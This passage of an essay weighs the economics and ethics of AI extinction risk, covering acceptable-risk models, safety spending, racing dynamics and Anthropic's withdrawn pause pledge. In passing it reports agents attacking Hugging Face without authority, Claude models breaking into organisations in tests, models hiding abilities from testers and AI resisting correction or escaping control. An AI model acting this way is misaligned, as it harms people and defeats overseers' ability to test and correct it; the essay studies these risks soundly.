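Longer life differs from greater wealth because lives are then at stake on both sides of the gamble. A tenth car adds little to a person's happiness, but a tenth healthy decade may be as good as the first. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3.

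Most of that increase comes from longer life rather than money. After an adjustment for births, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and the chance of dying adds another 1%. At that combined rate, a steady stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50, good years today. Halving the death rate to 0.5% raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Longer life alone would therefore justify a risk of up to 25%.

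The result depends on AI being the only way to get the cures. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate within 50 years, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the acceptable risk would be lower. The acceptable risk would also be lower if clinical trials and hospitals delayed the benefits, as critics of the AI companies' forecasts expect.

Discounting the future less, which gives more weight to people not yet born, can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no cures, and γ is 2, the acceptable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones lowers the discount rate. With no discounting it would fall to zero, because the gamble would risk an endless future for a limited gain. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

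The 91% figure deserves little weight in policy. In that calculation, the total yearly discount, including deaths, is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable. This assumes a society that declined the gamble would never reduce its death rate by any other means. If it could eventually find the same cures more safely, declining would delay them for some generations but protect the existence of all later generations.

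### What people should pay to reduce the risk

The same value of life can also be used to estimate how much to spend on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI and compares the danger with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income, mostly by staying at home, in response to Covid's mortality rate of around 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. But at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual income per head.

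In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to about 0.67%. This calculation includes only people alive now. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of national income a year.

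Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. If spending were five times less effective, the 15.8% would also fall to zero. The case for a large safety budget therefore depends on whether researchers could use the money effectively, which no one has measured.

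In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to guard against catastrophes, including AI disasters. They warn against defending this spending by appeal to the distant future, because that argument would also imply that people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments could not accept.

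Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stronger conclusion. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, and they break it into four parts:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare when it does. The last term covers an AI that starts with good goals, and *p*₄ is the chance that such an AI later goes wrong and resists correction. If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the total is about 19%.

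Their model also requires AI to take over for growth to explode, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The greatest benefit and the catastrophe therefore both depend on AI taking over. In the model, a society that kept people in charge would still grow faster than one without such AI, and would face no extinction risk from it. The assumption of no risk is optimistic, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without anyone giving them authority.

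Growiec and Prettner find that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of catastrophe, and might decline to develop such AI if some risk remained. The second conclusion fails only if utility has no upper limit, as in the logarithmic case, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

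The philosopher Nick Bostrom is far more willing to accept risk, although his earlier work helped make human extinction a serious subject of study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He objects to comparing it with Russian roulette because a player who declines stays safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine changes radically.

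His simplest calculation compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *p* is the risk of extinction from launching it, then launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

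The 97% figure depends on valuing the 1,400th year as much as the next one. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and his later calculations allow for this. He also leaves out people not yet born. He showed in 2003 that when they are counted, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He does not present the 2026 calculations as a complete guide to policy.

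Any single limit also hides conflicts between people's interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Jones likewise expects poor people to accept greater risks for growth. A healthy young person in a rich country should want to wait longer than a cancer patient, even if they agree on every probability.

### Objections to the calculation

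Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors hold that extinction is unlike a drug's side effect. Doctors can study a drug that harms some patients, withdraw it and compensate the victims' families, but nobody would remain to do any of that after an extinction. Jones's formula does not account for this difference, because it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones admits that many people would think extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

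Each individual faces the same 10% chance of dying in both cases, so the objection must rest on something beyond personal survival, such as the value of future people or of what a civilisation passes on. Most people seem to care about these. A parent who would take a risky drug to live longer might refuse if it could also kill their children.

Another problem is consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he can jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI might be risking, Häggström points out.

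Bostrom's surgery analogy is weak on consent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds of success are excellent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström suspects that most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over any project that affects the whole world. Häggström concedes that such a veto would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people wealthy. He asks instead for democratic approval, with elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree.

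Bostrom could answer that dying patients have not consented to delay either. That has some force, but a government that is slow to find a cure does not usually wrong people the way someone who exposes them to a new danger does. Leaving the decision to developers is also unlikely to produce the choice most people would make. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Developers can also expect profit and fame from success.

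The probabilities are guesses. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of p(doom) from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development. They put Amodei's at 10 to 25% and Elon Musk's at 10 to 20%. There are no past superintelligences to check these estimates against. Testing a model can help, but Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation, and that a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities.

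The calculations are still useful because they show what benefits someone must expect to justify accepting the risk they estimate. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings only greater wealth, but 29% if it also brings large medical benefits. If the risk were 10 to 25%, as the companies' leaders estimate, the companies' case for accepting it would have to rest mainly on longer and healthier lives, and much less on greater wealth.

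Applying a limit to each product separately would also be a mistake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that if every new model carried its own 2% risk, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival. If the risks are independent, the exact number is 35.

### The reply that risk is not a roll of dice

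In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, which safeguards they add and whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. He rejects the usual way of talking about AI, as if building it meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The same AI systems could also help defend against careless or malicious ones. The question is therefore how to build AI as well as whether to, and he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

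He is right that the probability can change, as OpenAI's experiments with instructions and software after the Hugging Face attack suggest. A calculation that treats *p* as fixed leaves out the decisions a developer has most control over.

But safety research uses computing power that could serve customers, and holding a model back postpones whatever good it would do. At some point a developer has to stop making the model safer and release it, accepting the risk that remains. Amodei agrees that this risk is never zero. Even a "very small" risk may still be unacceptable, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, as Häggström calculates.

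The dice reply therefore has people weigh a little more delay and effort against the risk they would remove, rather than AI against no AI. One more month of delay is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it causes through late treatments and other lost benefits. Amodei favours slowing down over stopping, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

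### What delay is worth

Bostrom's timing model makes this comparison exact. Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ for the lower rate after a successful launch, and *r* for the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

He sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 10.5% and the rule is to launch once the risk falls to 19%. At that level, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

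At this rate of safety progress, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, about eight months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%. Most readers will find it reckless to launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone, a result that follows from counting only the life-years of people now alive. If safety work went faster and researchers could halve the risk every year, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 3%.

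Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters. Before an advanced system exists, researchers can only study weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of rapid progress followed by diminishing returns. He recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. This advice depends on people being able to contain such a system while they study it.

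He adds that a developer should let test results change its plan. If it fixes a launch date in advance, it will launch too late if the system is safe and too early if it is dangerous. It is better to decide beforehand which results would justify launching, provided the developer is willing to keep waiting if the results are bad.

All of this assumes that safety research works at a known speed, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats that speed as the central unknown. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. Going slower doesn't change the danger from training, and it adds to the danger from operation unless research reduces it. Delay is therefore useful only to the extent that people learn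 more about safety from it.

Gan's main example takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the example, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A hypothetical regulator wants to cap the monthly risk at about 5% across three leading companies, while delaying progress by no more than a year so that a rival cannot catch up.

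Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that cap allows. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to it, so the research alone needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could satisfy both the cap and the deadline.

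A company can make a plan work by spending the first year only on safety research, then developing its models along the original path a year late. Computing power grows so quickly during that year that the company can follow the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research were only 69% as productive as assumed, this plan would cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

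On those numbers the delay looks well worth it, but Gan stresses that they are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. If losing control were as bad as extinction, the remaining 8% risk would be above Jones's 4.9% limit for a case where AI brings only wealth, but below his 29% limit for one where it also lengthens lives. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and does not convert one into the other.

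## The arguments for continuing to build

The calculations above mostly ask what humanity should do, as if one planner controlled all AI development. A company controls only its own work. If it stops, its rivals carry on, so its leaders can believe that the world is moving too fast and still decide to keep building. Anthropic has explained this reasoning in more detail than the other leading companies. It rests on five premises:

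1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. The risk depends on who builds it.
3. Safety research, and influence over the rest of the industry, require a company to work at the frontier.
4. The company's participation reduces the danger by more than it speeds up the race.
5. Abstaining would give up great benefits or let authoritarian states take the lead.

### Whether someone else will build it

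In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries, but that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Companies and governments have strong reasons to hurry. A RAND model of international competition over AGI suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models about every four to six weeks, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

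The problem with this premise is that it can be self-fulfilling, since each company may race because it expects the others to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when this happens. In its model, two firms that care only about their profits each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

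If the danger is low, racing is the stable outcome, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. If the danger is high enough, racing stops being stable, because even a selfish firm would rather wait than lose everything. In between, racing and holding back are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a chief executive who tells everyone that the race is inevitable may be helping to bring it about.

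Many people call the race to build frontier AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". There is good reason to doubt the label, because neither side gains from building AI first if that AI kills them.

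Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety framework, also rejects the label in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but his conclusion favours continuing. He thinks that if one of the leading companies paused, some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity rather than a warning.

The premise is therefore more convincing for one company than for the whole industry. Anthropic probably could not end the race by leaving it, but the leading companies together might be able to, so they cannot all justify continuing by saying that the others would continue anyway.

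### Whether the builder makes a difference

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse supports the claim that it matters who builds AI. To make the model hard to jailbreak, engineers had to add classifiers to the company's products and keep the classifiers cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky believes that people with other priorities would not have done this work without a public policy requiring it, although he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

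But careful companies also have accidents. Claude models broke into real organisations during Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's safety framework scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, but its score was still low. A reputation for caution is therefore a poor measure of how much safer a company is, although this evidence doesn't show that all developers are equally dangerous.

A company's behaviour may also change once more money is at stake. In *Anthropic*, an April 2023 note on the company's "Core views", Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had said nothing about anyone's incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also asked how Anthropic's actions would affect other companies, and whether those companies would take any notice of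 its safety research.

Matuschak quoted a harsher comment by Oliver, of the organisation Lightcone, who thought the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Oliver said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently collapsed. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as merely "adding another player to an AI arms race".

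Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company also has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yet Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). The admission is to his credit, but it also confirms that Matuschak was asking about a real pressure. Anthropic's past sacrifices are some evidence that it will make future ones, provided those are not much larger.

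### Whether safety research needs the largest models

In "Core views", Anthropic gives four reasons for studying large models:

- the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability;
- some safety methods work only on large models;
- researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow; and
- if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only tests on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

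One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue opposing sides to help a person judge who is right. Neither method works with a model that can barely follow an argument. In its September 2023 policy announcement, Anthropic again called work with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce the risk.

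These are good reasons for researchers to have access to frontier models, but access doesn't require building them, much less selling them. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the attack on Hugging Face learned a great deal from another company's agents. Some work, such as the data-filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, needs no frontier model.

A defender of Anthropic could answer that outsiders see only what a company lets them see, as the limits on that investigation show. Anthropic also argues that somebody has to build an organisation that knows how to put new safety research into products quickly. Governments could solve the access problem by giving independent researchers a legal right of access, but such an organisation would still be needed.

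A company can also have a frontier model without releasing it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research. It began deploying Claude when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The delay avoided some acceleration of AI development, but a company that releases nothing can keep paying for larger models only if someone funds it without expecting a product.

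"Core views" also says when the argument would fail. In what Anthropic calls a pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". The company says it should assume it might be in such a scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic has never said clearly what evidence would make it halt. Without such a test, a failed safety experiment can always be used to justify more research on a larger model.

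### The race to the top

A small company's precautions would do little for the world if they affected only its own models. Anthropic hopes to influence other developers through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff or customers. Detailed public accounts of the risks should also help society supervise the whole industry.

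Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that a careful company should rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

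The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that the method works. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies followed, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because its *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges that the British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies. The generally low scores in Stelling and colleagues' comparison also suggest that the companies copied the form of Anthropic's policy more readily than its stricter commitments. Still, the policy has given Anthropic more influence over rivals and legislators than most small companies ever have.

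Amodei concedes that the method has a cost. It works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Acceleration by people who worry about safety

Before they founded the company, Anthropic's founders accelerated the field and helped start the race that they later treated as a given. Several of them worked out the scaling laws, and their team then led the training of GPT-3, which "Core views" calls arguably the first modern large language model.

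Their defenders can say that somebody would soon have discovered the same relationship. They may be right, but even a delay of two or three years would have given safety researchers more time, and few companies were then prepared to spend so heavily on the idea. By 2023 Anthropic generally did not publish its capability research, because it did not want to speed up progress. Releasing a strong product can still show rivals what is possible and give them a reason to catch up.

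### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how competition could make AI more dangerous. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

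A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

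*s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if this is more than 1.

With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and five run a 60% risk. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because teams gain little by skimping on safety when skill decides the race.

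Knowledge of capabilities can also increase the risk. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know who is ahead. The one case in which adding teams can reduce the risk is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only teams that know they are weak cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

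The warning about information seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. But Armstrong and his co-authors have each team choose its precautions once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other. In that model, a firm that openly abandons restraint faces a quick response, while one that hides its progress can build a lead first.

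*Racing to the Precipice* counts against entering the race, but its model gives every team the same enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds another team winning. Anthropic claims to be different, which in the model means having a low *e*. A team that didn't care who won would take every precaution, but it would probably lose to the others.

### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

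They also identify a critical number of firms. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI until their number passes this point, after which they expect it to do them more harm than good but keep racing anyway. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how an executive can sincerely fear the technology and still spend billions on it. It is a weak moral defence, because a firm that adds to the danger is harming people who never had the choice.

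The paper nonetheless suggests that a careful entrant could help. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A public project designed to put safety first could have the same effect in some circumstances. The firm's commitment has to be binding, because rivals have no reason to respond to good intentions that it may later abandon.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much restraint by one company would achieve. In his illustrative scenario, which is much the same as the one in his work on risk ceilings, development at full speed takes 18 months. A common rule that served the joint interests of three competing companies would extend this to 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down part of the way, and the world gets only part of the benefit.

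Gan's model also suggests that a race to the top that doesn't slow companies down would leave the risk of catastrophe high. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. The common rule would bring it down to about 4%. These figures partly reflect Gan's assumptions, since he set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

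One of Gan's results goes against Anthropic's habit of keeping capability research to itself. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace. Gan doesn't expect this to happen, because real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When a safer newcomer lowers the risk

The case for continuing to build depends on how a developer's entry changes the total risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if any existing company builds powerful AI first, and 5% if a newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 30% chance of being first and its entry changes nothing else, the total risk falls from 10% to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10%, or 8.5%.

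But its entry may make the others hurry. The newcomer accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the total risk, so the 70% of cases in which a rival wins can add at most 8.5 points before the total exceeds the original 10%. If competition raises the rivals' risk by more than about 2.1 points, to above 12.1% (8.5/0.7), the careful newcomer has made the world more dangerous.

In general, entry helps only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than *q*(*r* − *a*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the newcomer's chance of being first, *a* is its own risk and *r* is the rivals' original risk.

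| Newcomer's chance of being first | Newcomer's own risk | Largest acceptable rise in the rivals' 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6 points |
| 30% | 2% | 3.4 points |
| 30% | 5% | 2.1 points |
| 30% | 8% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 5% | 5.0 points |

The more likely the newcomer is to win, the more its entry can raise rivals' risk without increasing the total risk, which is one reason a safety-minded company might want to lead. Competition can also make the newcomer less safe. If the race pushes its own risk from 5% to 7%, the acceptable rise in rivals' risk shrinks from 2.1 percentage points to 1.3. But if a race to the top makes rivals safer, entry can reduce the total risk even if the newcomer never comes first.

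All of this assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. That may be true if one system quickly becomes more powerful than everything else, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and they could have done so whether or not OpenAI was ahead of anyone. If the newcomer's 5% risk is separate from its rivals' 10%, the combined risk is 14.5%. To bring the total back below 10%, the newcomer would have to cut its rivals' risk almost in half, to about 5.3%, so influencing them would matter far more than being first.

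Nobody knows the real values, but people could narrow them down. Independent testers could give every company's models the same tests and count how often agents break out per thousand hours of work, which would help show whether *a* is lower than *r*. Such tests would be less informative about dangers that appear only in more capable models. The chance of being first is easier to estimate, from computing power and the gaps between companies' best models.

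Anthropic's effect on rivals is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what they would have done without Anthropic. Internal documents could show whether a company shortened its testing or brought forward a release in response to a competitor's launch. Researchers could also look at what rivals did in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although that was too short to change anyone's training plans.

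### Lost benefits and authoritarian states

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include AI's great benefits and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first.

The argument from benefits is hard to combine with the claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway. If Anthropic closed and its rivals built much the same models, patients would still get most of the same cures. Anthropic's own contribution would be only what it did better or sooner than they did. The benefits are therefore a much stronger reason against stopping all development than against one company's leaving.

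The same is true of competition with China. If one American developer withdrew, the lead would most likely pass to another. A company that says its withdrawal would give China the lead has to show that the remaining American developers are too weak or careless to stay ahead. Amodei's concern is again a reason against a pause that binds only democracies.

Some writers doubt that racing China is wise even for a whole country. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that in such a race "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and replies that international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, would carry much smaller risks and secure most of the benefits people hope to get from racing. Cooperation requires each side to be able to check what the other is doing, so the strength of this reply depends on the inspection methods available.

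The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows what can go wrong when both sides think like Aschenbrenner. A government that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster has an enmity, *e*, of 1. With two teams and μ at 1, the model gives a 50% risk of disaster if both have that level of enmity, and no risk if each considers the other's victory only half as bad. Fear of the Chinese Communist Party may well be justified, but it still makes skimping on precautions rational. A developer that takes the China premise seriously needs some way to keep that fear from weakening its own precautions.

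### The promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic's safety framework was a test of whether a company that believed this argument would hold back when its safeguards were not ready. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities and were loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

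In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic also said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own added. It would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

The promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

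On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. It now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from theft by states, instead of requiring this of itself.

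Anthropic's reason was almost identical to the case for continuing to build. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 it had ruled out citing rivals' dangerous models to justify its own. It may now cite the risks from other companies' systems to justify going ahead, provided it explains the comparison publicly. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

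In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

Karnofsky says the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment. If staff declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop for years, because it saw no other way to protect the weights from a determined state. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not passed those thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

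Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of helping beginners make biological or chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped amid such uncertainty might appear to be raising a false alarm. He does not believe that a policy like this will lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own.

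Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They would rather Anthropic admit what it will not do than leave in place a promise it would break. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also say that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

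The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that even if Anthropic was right to change course, people should hold it to account for making a promise it was inevitably going to break. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

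The withdrawal weakens the case for continuing even if Anthropic's reasons were good. The promise was evidence that a careful company would act differently from its rivals when caution put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had required the company to stop. The withdrawal also makes Anthropic's next promise less convincing to rivals, which matters if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that only a credible commitment slows them down. In Anthropic's favour, Gan's model supports the company's claim that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

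Anthropic has kept part of its old promise, under narrower conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model capable of automating or dramatically accelerating AI research, it says it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. By July 8 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Under the February text, Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and its duty to wait ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

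## The same claims used to argue for slowing down or stopping

In September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He still held all three claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he expected AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he had come to believe that AI's abilities were growing faster than the work of making them safe.

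Other people who accept the three claims want to ban advanced AI, prepare for it, or build it faster. Each conclusion needs a premise beyond those claims.

| Conclusion | Extra premise | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until someone shows that going further is safe | Developers cannot learn to control superintelligence by building towards it | Safety methods that keep working as models improve |
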